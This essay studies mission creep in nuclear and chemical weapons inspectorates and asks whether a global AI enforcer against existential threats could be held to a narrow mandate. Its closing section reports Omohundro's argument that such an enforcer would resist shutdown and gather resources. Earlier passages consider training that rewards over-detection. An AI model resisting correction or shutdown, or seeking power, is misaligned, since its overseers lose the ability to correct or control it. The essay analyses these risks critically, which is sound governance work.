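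Safeguards work much like an audit. A state declares its nuclear sites and material and reports every change, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. A factory that starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg should have 320 kg left. If inspectors measure the containers and find only 311 kg, the missing 9 kg is more than a significant quantity, and the state has to explain where it went.

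Between inspectors' visits, seals show whether anybody has opened a container, and cameras record who enters the storage area. An older IAEA paper also lists devices that monitor movement, radiation and reactor power. The IAEA says it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

A mandate stays narrow when it covers something countable, because everyone then has the same test of what matters. The American government could argue that any phone record was "relevant" to terrorism, but whether a kilogram of plutonium is missing from a store is a question of fact. The standard agreement also requires inspectors to concentrate on material that could readily be made into weapons and to keep checks on other material to a minimum.

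Counting can miss large amounts of plutonium, though. A large reprocessing plant can extract 8,000 kg of it a year from spent reactor fuel. A 1% measurement error could hide the loss of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants also rely heavily on cameras and monitors.

The thresholds are open to dispute too. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that they are about eight times too high, and that the threshold for plutonium should be 1 kg. Adopting that figure would mean many more inspections, but the agency could not do so quietly because the current figure is public.

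### From declared sites to whole countries

For about twenty years, inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings close to the ones they had been visiting.

In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Rockwood, who worked in the agency's legal office for 28 years, argues that the agency had always had the right to look for hidden material. The governments that negotiated the standard agreement in 1970 and 1971 explicitly rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to what a state reported. Between 1991 and 1993, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors confirmed this right in decisions about South Africa, Romania and North Korea. Inspectors would now check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct.

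If Rockwood is right, the nuclear agency's practice caught up with a mandate that was already broader than most people had assumed. Section 213 of the Patriot Act was also broad from the start, since it always allowed secret searches in drug cases. But when the agency extended its inspections to the whole of a country, it was still guarding against the original danger.

The agency still had few ways to find hidden material, and some of the tools it wanted required new legal authority. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that states can sign. It requires them to report such things as uranium mines, fuel research and exports of specialised equipment. It also lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of enriched uranium.

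Each state decides for itself whether to accept the protocol. In 2024, according to IAEA figures, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 137 of these also had the protocol in force. The other 45 had only the older, narrower arrangement, 27 years after the Board approved the protocol. By contrast, when Congress widened section 702, members who voted against the change could not exempt their constituents.

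### The dispute over the "state-level concept"

The next change, which the agency came to call the state-level concept, was harder to define. The agency had traditionally applied the same inspection schedule to every facility of a given type. In the early 2000s it began to plan inspections for each country as a whole, using everything it knew about that country. In Rockwood's example, if the agency is confident that nobody in a country is secretly extracting plutonium, inspectors can visit an ordinary power reactor there once a year instead of four times. The savings mattered because the agency's workload was growing and its safeguards budget was not.

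In 2012 Russia began to object, and some other states shared its concerns. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), governments asked whether the agency's unusually deep investigation of Iran was a trial of methods it would later use everywhere. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, the Russian ambassador Berdennikov (2014) argued that the old system was hard to bias because the type of facility and the amount of material determined the number of visits. Under the new system, he said, officials could go easy on friendly countries and harass others. He also feared that intelligence services would pass tips to the agency so that inspectors would check them, turning its safeguards department "into their branch".

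The member states asked for an explanation and found the first one, 11 pages long, inadequate. After six technical meetings, they received a much fuller one, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The agency promised in it that the concept would create no new rights or obligations and would not change how it interpreted existing ones. Material accounting would remain central, and only six facts about a country could affect its inspections, including its type of agreement, its nuclear industry and its record of cooperation. The member states then adopted by consensus a resolution requiring the agency to get a state's agreement on the practical arrangements for any new measure on its territory.

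Berdennikov welcomed these limits but wanted more. He said that two of the six factors depended on the opinion of the agency's own staff, and that a third was so vague that it could cover almost anything. He also wanted the agency to disclose the origin of any outside information it used and defend that information before the Board.

Rockwood worried about the opposite danger. Some governments were using the dispute to deny that the agency could look for undeclared material in states without the Additional Protocol, such as Iran. Accepting that argument would have meant ignoring the lesson of Iraq. Like the accusations of mission creep that annoyed Richard Holbrooke, complaints that a mandate was expanding could be used to weaken it.

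Still, the critics had found a real difference between counting plutonium in a store and searching for activities that may not exist. The search requires inspectors to judge how suspicious a country looks, and the serious argument about the agency's mandate began over those judgments.

### Letting inspectors in without giving away secrets

Inspectors could learn much that is unrelated to weapons. The standard agreement therefore requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and restricts who may see what inspectors learn. A state can also refuse a particular inspector.

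The Additional Protocol adds "managed access", under which a company that makes centrifuge parts can ask to cover a machine or switch off a screen before inspectors enter. The restrictions must still let the agency establish that the site holds no undeclared nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar rules, and during some inspections the host can limit sample analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals. This lets inspectors establish that a factory is not making nerve agent without learning the recipe for its pesticide.

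Nuclear warheads present this problem in its hardest form. An inspector may need to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a dismantled warhead, but the radiation it gives off could reveal secrets of the warhead's design. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a solution called an information barrier:

1. The host puts the container next to radiation detectors inside a shielded enclosure.
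2. A computer in the enclosure checks whether plutonium is present, whether it is of weapons grade, and whether there is more than an agreed minimum.
3. A green light comes on if the container passes and a red one if it fails.
4. The inspector sees only the light, and the system keeps none of the measurements.

The host has reason to fear that the device will leak the measurements, and the inspector has reason to fear that the host has rigged it to always show green. One remedy is to build several identical devices from simple parts. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and another to take apart, and can also test the devices on material whose contents are not secret.

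Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the three parties never put the system into routine use. Information barriers are therefore good evidence that a machine can report the answer to one question and withhold everything else it has measured, which matters for an AI enforcer, but much weaker evidence that rival governments would rely on such a machine for years.

### Two inspectorates that went further

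After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 km. The IAEA handled the nuclear side. The commission could demand to go almost anywhere, and Iraq faced sanctions until it complied. The commission's achievements included destroying more than 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions.

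The commission also became useful to spies. Its inspectors were mostly on loan from governments, and it depended on American equipment and intelligence. In 1999 The Washington Post reported that US intelligence had hidden antennas in the system that relayed pictures from the commission's cameras, and had used them to listen to the Iraqi military without telling the commission. Separately, the commission had itself eavesdropped, with help from several governments, to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. That arguably served its mandate, but the information it gathered about Saddam Hussein's security services was also useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him.

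A member government used its place inside the commission for its own purpose, without any change to the commission's mandate. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let the commission back.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons widened its work openly. At first its investigators in Syria could report that chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team to identify those responsible, and in 2017 Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 the organisation's member states voted 82 to 24 to let it assign blame itself. Russia objected that this went beyond the treaty and took over the Security Council's role. Investigators have since blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018.

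Naming the attacker goes only slightly beyond the purpose of a treaty that bans chemical weapons, and the states made the decision in public. But any member could have blocked a treaty amendment by voting against it. This decision needed only two-thirds of the votes cast, so the new power applied even though Syria and Russia opposed it.

| | IAEA safeguards | UN commission in Iraq | Chemical weapons organisation |
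|---|---|---|---|
| What widened | Places and information | Purpose and users | The kind of finding |
| Who agreed to it | For the Additional Protocol, each state for itself | No open decision | More than two-thirds of the states voting |
| Pressure on a state that refused access | A report to the Security Council | Sanctions and the threat of air strikes | A report to member states or the Security Council |

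### Which explanation fits?

Precise definitions can't be the whole explanation. The commission in Iraq also had precise limits, down to the range of a missile, but they didn't stop a government with its own people and equipment inside the commission from gathering other information. Definitions restrict what counts as a finding, but they are less effective at restricting what inspectors, or those who lend them equipment, notice.

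State consent explains more. It accounts for the slow, uneven spread of the Additional Protocol, and the lack of consent helps explain what happened in Iraq. The need for consent also gives the agency a reason to keep inspections narrow, since a government that suspects spying can refuse to sign the next agreement.

Having rival states on the board seems to help keep inspection narrow, but less than one might expect. Russia's objections made the IAEA write down the limits of its state-level concept. But the chemical weapons organisation also has rival states among its members, and a large majority there outvoted the minority. The IAEA's Board can outvote Russia and China too. The critics did well in 2014 partly because the agency wanted consensus. Consensus has become harder to reach because Washington and Moscow have drifted apart on nuclear verification, a trend that was about a decade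 old when Hibbs (2020) described it.

An inspectorate short of money is unlikely to look for extra work, but the tight budget was also one reason for the state-level concept, the most disputed change.

The remaining explanation is that the agency is weak. It cannot force its way into a site, seize uranium or fine anyone, so no police force or ministry would gain much by borrowing its powers. Its data are also less tempting than phone records or DNA, because a list of plutonium containers is useful only to a military planner, not to police working on a drug case.

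The effects of consent and weakness are hard to separate, because a state that can refuse a new agreement can usually also turn inspectors away. Based on a comparison of three inspectorates, the most likely explanation is that states' consent determined how the IAEA's mandate grew, and that few people tried to use the agency for anything else because it was weak.

### What weakness cost in Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters'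 *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but the agency lost track of the uranium. Before the war, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% typical of weapons. This stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) notes that inspectors should normally verify such material every month. By mid-November 2026, they had not done so for 17 months.

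The agency tried persuasion, and in September 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, signed an agreement with Iran's foreign minister in Cairo on how inspections would resume. The bombed sites stayed closed. The agency told Iran that the country could not suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances", according to a report by the IAEA (2025). A second war began in February 2026. In June, ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) reported that Grossi expected visits to the enrichment sites under an interim deal between Iran and the United States. That week Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to grant access, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

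On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the strongest step it can normally take. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China oppose the decision and can veto any resolution. But when the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work, then imposed sanctions when it refused. So how much the agency's weakness matters depends on whether the great powers agree.

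Inspectors visited Iran's undamaged Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that these were the only inspections in the country that quarter. Bushehr's reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, which is about the least worrying material in Iran. In a joint statement, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), the UK, the United States, France and Germany complain that Iran allows inspections when they suit its interests.

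Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said inspections could not resume until the agency condemned the attacks. Iran has also raised concerns about confidentiality, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The agency circulates its reports on Iran to member states, including the two countries that bombed Iran. These concerns don't excuse hiding enough uranium for ten bombs, but after what happened in Iraq, the fear that inspection data will help an attacker is not absurd.

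A stronger agency might have gone to Isfahan anyway, but it is less clear that force would have produced better knowledge. The bombing was a form of enforcement, and it ended the inspections that had tracked the stockpile.

### Would inspectors with power to enforce stay narrow?

The UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons in the 1990s suggests that inspectors with stronger powers might not stay within a narrow role. It could demand access to presidential palaces and security offices, which gave a foreign intelligence service a strong reason to infiltrate it. A spy would learn less inside the IAEA, and a state that suspected spying could keep the agency's inspectors out.

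But inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with equally sweeping rights of access and behaved differently. The new commission's staff were UN employees, and its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but insisted that the commission should not pass information back to them. The IAEA also returned and found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and Rockwood points out that it was right. The United States and Britain wanted a different finding, and they invaded in March 2003 anyway. The inspectors had kept to their mandate under heavy pressure, though for less than four months.

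Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, the European Commission runs its own nuclear inspectorate and can punish companies that break the rules. It can withdraw their nuclear material or place them under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 it imposed outside administration on a German fuel manufacturer that had sent uranium to the United States without recording it. The company challenged the decision in the European Court of Justice and lost. The inspectors have had real powers for more than sixty years and still deal with nuclear material.

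So the power to enforce does not make an inspectorate expand its mandate. Euratom's inspectors check material that can be counted, their targets are companies that can go to court, and no member government controls them. Their powers are also modest. Euratom can take over a fuel company for four months, but it has never had to force its way into a hostile state. The IAEA could not do that in Iran, and a worldwide enforcer would sometimes have to.

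## Can "existential threats only" be written as a rule?

"Existential threats only" makes a poor rule because almost anything people do can slightly change the risk of extinction. A list of forbidden acts is easier to keep to, but it can miss a new danger. The two best-known proposals for a worldwide enforcer don't solve this problem, and both would reach well beyond existential threats.

### Bostrom's supermajority

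*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One example would be a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would use it whatever the penalty, so Bostrom argues that a state could protect its cities only by watching everybody closely enough to stop attacks during preparation.

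Bostrom's illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they come in. If the AI detects something suspicious, a human officer looks at the footage and can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. Bostrom calls the device a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, and does not say whether such a system would be desirable overall.

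His argument supports only a capacity to suppress acts that "a very large supermajority" of the population very strongly condemns. A world authority would need the power to prevent devastation, but not the power to make states cooperate on other matters. These limits would stop the DNA-synthesis enforcer from policing patents or most dissent.

A supermajority test would not keep the system away from burglary or murder, because it measures how many people condemn an act, not how much damage the act does. Bostrom counts crime control as a benefit. He estimates that if the Panopticon cost about $140 per person per year, governments could watch everyone for less than 1% of world economic output, and would plausibly save money through ordinary law enforcement alone. A finance minister who accepted that estimate could support the system to save money, without believing in black balls.

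The test also seems to apply country by country, since Bostrom refers to "domestic stakeholders" and weights them by their power. In surveys in some countries, more than nine in ten people said society should not accept homosexuality. Yet the test would not cover some dangerous work that many experts defend, such as experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily.

Bostrom's definition of the danger also covers more than extinction. He counts an event as devastating civilisation if it is at least as bad as one that kills 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. He wanted a level of harm that would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic surveillance, and a disaster can reach that level without killing everyone.

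In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones. Such a map would help to draft a narrow mandate, because an enforcer could then watch for particular technologies. He also warns that expanded surveillance might radicalise people and so increase the number who want to destroy civilisation. His main illustration is a character in a science fiction novel, so the warning is a hypothesis rather than a finding.

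### Goertzel's nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would protect people from their own technology while researchers worked out how to build far more powerful AI safely. The proposal has two limits that look strict. The AI must hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, and it has a "strong inhibition" against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance.

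But the AI also has a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of things like food, housing and computers. These are good aims, and they would give it a reason to intervene in hospitals, farming and the property market from its first day.

Another of the AI's goals is to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out the others, which in effect protects its own power. The AI could treat encrypted phones as such a threat because they make surveillance harder, even though they don't endanger humanity.

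Goertzel's majority rule is also looser than Bostrom's standard. Suppose the AI wants to close all amateur biology laboratories, and 55% of people would object. Goertzel's rule might allow the closure, since 55% may not be a strong majority. Bostrom's argument would support the closure only if nearly everyone condemned amateur biology. Goertzel's rule also does little to protect unpopular minorities, and it requires the AI to predict what people would think.

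The time limit is not firm either. If nobody has solved the underlying problem after 200 years, Goertzel suggests relaunching the AI for a couple of hundred more. He answers "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw soon after the launch. Because the AI would resist changes to its goals, its mandate would be hard to widen later, but equally hard to narrow if it had been too wide from the start. Goertzel wants the AI to stay open to the suggestion that it has misread its goals, but concedes that it could misread that instruction too.

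Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the AI nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) reports this criticism and describes four levels of nanny. The least ambitious is a surveillance system without much intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. It would still need worldwide reach but would have to look for only one forbidden act.

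### Eight lives or ten million

Suppose the enforcer's rule is to minimize the risk of extinction. Amateur biology clubs teach people to edit genes, and banning them might cut the risk by one in a billion, in which case the rule would require a ban. With 8 billion people alive, the ban would save 8 lives on average (8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁹). Many people would think that too little to justify closing every club in the world.

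Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, 10¹⁶ people are still to come. If they count as much as people alive today, the same ban saves 10 million lives on average (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹), and almost no ordinary freedom could outweigh that. A ban with a thousandth of the effect would still save 10,000 lives on average, so the enforcer would probably impose it too.

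The enforcer's purpose would not have changed, but its targets would keep widening, and would soon include politics, because the rule sets no level of risk that the enforcer may ignore. An election in a nuclear-armed country surely changes the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion, so an AI that minimised that risk would have a reason to interfere with the result.

A careful risk minimiser would also count the side effects of its own bans. Banning a biology club might prevent a member from going on to invent a vaccine, and resentment of the enforcer might start a war. The risk from such effects could easily exceed one in a billion, so the calculation might favour leaving the clubs alone. But nobody can measure risks that small, whether from the clubs or from the bans. The outcome would depend on the enforcer's guesses, which its controllers would have no way to check.

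A minimum level of risk would help, provided the drafters specify whether it applies to each ban or to a whole programme of bans. Suppose the enforcer may act only against risks of at least one in a million. Ten thousand bans, each addressing a one-in-a-billion risk, together address a risk of one in 100,000, so the enforcer could get past the limit by describing them as a single programme.

A list of prohibited acts avoids these calculations. If the treaty forbids making any of 100 named viruses without a licence, the enforcer has no reason to care about elections, however much they matter to human survival. Its task is closer to that of a nuclear inspector checking whether plutonium is missing from a store. The drawback is that somebody could design a virus that isn't on the list.

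### Eight million false alarms

Even a rule with a clear purpose needs a threshold for how much suspicion is enough to act on. Suppose 800 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting a catastrophe. A detector catches them all and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 8 million people. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is 800 ÷ 8,000,800, or about 1 in 10,000.

Bostrom imagines a world where nuclear bombs are easy to make. He thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, there would probably be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He is predicting this, not recommending it. Jailing everyone this detector flagged would lock up 10,000 innocent people per plotter, so the detector would have to produce a hundredth as many false alarms to reach that ratio.

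The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to use more data. Suppose the detector used people's purchases, and the enforcer then checks the messages of everyone it flagged, with a test that wrongly suspects 1% of innocent people. That leaves 80,000 innocent people under suspicion. An equally accurate check of their bank records leaves 800, or one for each plotter. These figures assume that the tests make unrelated mistakes, but a microbiologist who buys unusual equipment probably writes unusual messages too. The real numbers would therefore fall more slowly, and the enforcer would seek travel and medical records as well.

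Each extra source would reduce the number of innocent people under suspicion, so even someone who cares about privacy might have a reason to support it. A mandate could grow this way without any change of purpose or bad faith.

One of two other remedies is to watch fewer people. If the DNA-synthesis enforcer checked only a million customers, an error rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Bostrom suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers, which would give partial protection without watching everybody.

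The other is to make a false alarm less harmful. Holding an innocent customer's parcel while someone phones them is more tolerable than imprisoning them, and Bostrom notes that a milder policy could just keep people under weak suspicion away from dangerous equipment. A well-drafted rule would therefore require stronger evidence for harsher action, so that a weak suspicion justified only a short delay.

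### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Legislators have already had to define catastrophe for laws on advanced AI, and their thresholds are far below extinction. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. The text, in State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

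- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 combines a threshold with a list. A model whose bad medical advice killed sixty people would probably not count as catastrophic, because bad advice isn't on the list. Because the harm must come from a "single incident," officials can't add up many small harms. But the risk of an AI stealing $1.1 billion without hurting anybody would count.

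California and New York both lowered the number of victims in their legal thresholds before settling on the final text. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act set the figure at 100 deaths when the governor first signed it in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amending bill in the New York State Senate (2026) replaced this with California's figure of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The governor signed the final version in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

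These state laws mainly make companies publish safety plans and report incidents, but several federal proposals would let the government block a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. The MONITOR Act goes furthest because companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

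A draft bill from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would make blocking a model much harder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model must pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department.

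| Rule | Harm | Likelihood | What it would justify or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's definition of devastation | 15% of humanity dead, or world output more than halved for over a decade | Extremely likely without drastic measures | Much stronger policing and global governance |
| California and New York | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion | Foreseeable and material | Safety plans and reports |
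| Anthropic's draft | The same | Foreseeable and imminent | A court order blocking the model |

Anthropic's draft protects strongly against mission creep because it has a short closed list, a number, and a judge who need not accept the government's view of the danger. Critics think it would also stop the government from acting when it should. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because a model could teach thousands of people to make a pathogen long before any particular attack was near. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite a clause that overrides some state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

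Fifty people are about one 160-millionth of humanity, but there are good reasons to set the threshold that low. When someone orders the parts of a virus, nobody can know whether the outbreak would kill 50 people or 5 billion, so an official who had to prove a risk of extinction would hardly ever succeed. A smaller disaster may also be the only warning of a larger one. A low threshold is fairly harmless when it only triggers a report, but if a legislature later attached stronger powers to it, officials could use it to justify a great deal of intrusion.

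A threshold set as a fixed sum of money also loosens over time, even if no one amends it. At 3% inflation, $1 billion loses half its real value in about 24 years, so a law that still used that figure would by then apply to disasters half as large.

### From AI safety to AI security

A body's remit can change even faster than a threshold can. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study the dangers of advanced AI, including its use in weapons and the loss of human control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also created a team to join the Home Office in studying criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse.

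The remit therefore narrowed in some areas and widened in others on the same day. Governments have good reason to study fraud and child abuse images, but neither threatens human survival. This was a mild case, because ministers made the change openly and the institute does research and cannot close anything down. Still, a body set up largely out of concern about extreme risks had taken on ordinary crime within fifteen months. The word "security" made that easy because it covers both fraud and nerve agents.

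### Lists, thresholds and judgement

A list is the easiest limit to check, since the treaty states can see whether the enforcer acted against something that wasn't on it. But how narrow the list stays depends on the procedure for adding to it, as the listing of drug cartels as terrorists showed. SB 53 handles this well. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers. Its review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the technical terms can keep up with the industry while the meaning of "catastrophe" stays the same.

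Thresholds exclude trivial cases, but somebody has to forecast how large, likely and imminent the harm is, and could exaggerate any of the three. A general standard, such as "acts that threaten human survival", relies even more on judgement, but it is the only kind of rule that covers a black ball nobody has foreseen. Its drawback is that whoever judges the danger also decides how far the power extends, as with Hamilton's standing armies.

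The best draft for the DNA-synthesis enforcer would probably use all three but give judgement the least power. A list of pathogens and their close variants would determine which orders the enforcer could stop outright, and a threshold would set how strong its evidence had to be. If an order looked dangerous but matched nothing on the list, the enforcer could hold it for 72 hours while the treaty states decided whether to add the sequence.

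This would catch some new threats but delay some harmless research. If the states could not agree in time, the enforcer would have to release an order that it believed could end civilisation. The drafters could instead let it keep blocking the order, but then the enforcer would be setting the limits of its mandate by its own judgement.

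## Would an AI enforcer creep more or less than a human agency?

An AI enforcer would probably have fewer reasons of its own to widen its mandate than a human agency. But its controllers could widen it more easily, and fewer people would be in a position to refuse. If the DNA-synthesis enforcer started closing drug laboratories on its own judgement, the AI would be at fault. If its controllers, the treaty states, ordered the closures, they would be at fault, and the AI's obedience would make the problem worse.

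| Human cause of creep | Does it affect the AI? | Does it affect the controllers? |
|---|---|---|
| Careers and a taste for power | Not automatically | Yes |
| Quiet years and a budget to defend | Only if training rewards detections | Yes |
| Fear of blame | Only as a penalty set in training | Yes |
| Panic after an attack | Probably not | Yes |
| Low cost of the next use | Yes, more than in a human agency | Yes, more than in a human agency |
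| Elastic words in the mandate | Yes | Yes |

### What a machine would lack

Goertzel holds that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. He sees no reason why an AI built to pursue certain goals would become greedy and swap them for others. An AI also has no pension or reputation to protect, and it could keep the same threshold for acting right after an attack as before it.

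Goertzel is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring ambition, but he had in mind software whose designers write its goals in explicitly. Companies train today's models on examples and rewards, and nobody can directly read the goals that result, so training could reproduce some of the pressures that lead human agencies to expand their missions. If developers reward the enforcer for each dangerous order it catches, it may learn to classify too many orders as dangerous, much as an agency director might exaggerate threats to win funding.

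Fear of blame also has an equivalent in an AI enforcer. If training penalises a missed plot 10,000 times as heavily as a false alarm, the enforcer should halt any order with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. That would make it very cautious, but the treaty states could at least look up the ratio and argue about it, which they can't do with a minister's fear of bad headlines.

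Engineers could also log an AI's decisions and replay them. To test the enforcer for bias, they could run the same order through it a thousand times, changing only the buyer's nationality. The tribunal that judged Poole's school surveillance had to rely on forms and witnesses, and could not rerun the education officer's decision with a different family.

### Cheap to extend, with nobody to refuse

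A human agency needs people for each new task. Suppose it handles 10 million DNA orders a year and wants to check each one for links to drugs. At five minutes an order, it would need about 490 more full-time staff, and somebody would have to approve their salaries. A capable AI would need only a new instruction and some computing time to do the same checks.

Staff shortages limit mission creep even where the technology is already in place. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, notes that licence plate readers often produce more alerts than police can follow up, so officers frequently switch them off. An AI enforcer that could follow up every alert would not face this limit.

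Staff can also refuse. In March 2004 the US Justice Department declined to recertify the warrantless surveillance programme that President George W. Bush had authorised after September 11. Until 2003, only one lawyer in the office that advises on the legality of such programmes had known about it. His successors found serious legal and factual flaws in his reasoning and persuaded James Comey, the acting attorney general while John Ashcroft was in intensive care. White House officials went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature, but he told them that Comey was now the attorney general.

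Bush renewed the programme anyway the next day. Comey and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and Mueller drafted a letter withdrawing the FBI from the programme. Bush then gave in on part of the programme. According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, quoted in emptywheel's *2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013), he rescinded the authority to collect internet metadata (records of who contacted whom online) in bulk on 19 March, and the NSA stopped a week later. Officials immediately began seeking a court order to recreate the authority, which the surveillance court granted that July.

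The refusal stopped one kind of collection for about four months and brought it under a judge's oversight. Even this modest result was possible only because the programme needed signatures and the FBI's cooperation. If an AI does the work, fewer people can limit a programme by withholding their signature or cooperation.

An AI could refuse unlawful orders too, if its developers trained it to. But copies of one model would tend to make the same decision. If each of 50 officials independently has a 5% chance of refusing or leaking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If 50 copies of a model all decide alike, that chance is still 5%. Real officials don't decide independently, however. The NSA's director briefed 80 to 90 employees on the programme in 2001, promising to do what the president had authorised and "not one photon or electron more", and the programme stayed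 out of the newspapers for four years.

### How laws change when people break them

Perfect enforcement can also prevent a society from noticing that a rule is bad. Custers argues that legal systems develop partly because people break rules and officials let some of them get away with it. In the 1970s and 1980s many Western countries stopped prosecuting blasphemy, and many of them later repealed the laws. Civil disobedience can force an unfair rule onto the agenda when the people it hurts have no say in parliament. Offenders who end up in court also give judges a chance to reinterpret the rule. When technology makes an offence impossible, nobody can break the rule in protest or be tried for breaking it.

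Custers compares this to evolution, in which a species needs some variation to adapt. He concedes that most mutations are harmful and most rule-breaking does no good, and he doesn't propose a legal right to break the law.

His argument is weak against the enforcer's original task, because hardly anyone thinks society would learn something useful from people building pandemic viruses. It is much stronger against the extra tasks. If the enforcer also stopped every breach of drug or patent law, a bad patent rule might survive because nobody could show what happens without it.

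### When the goal itself favours more power

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and protect themselves, because both help with almost any goal. Suppose the enforcer's controllers want to switch it off for a year to correct its mandate. At the 1 in 1,000 yearly risk assumed earlier, it would calculate that the shutdown would lead to up to eight million more deaths on average. If its only goal is to minimise those deaths, it has a strong reason, even without a survival instinct, to prevent the shutdown and to acquire whatever money, computers or influence would help.

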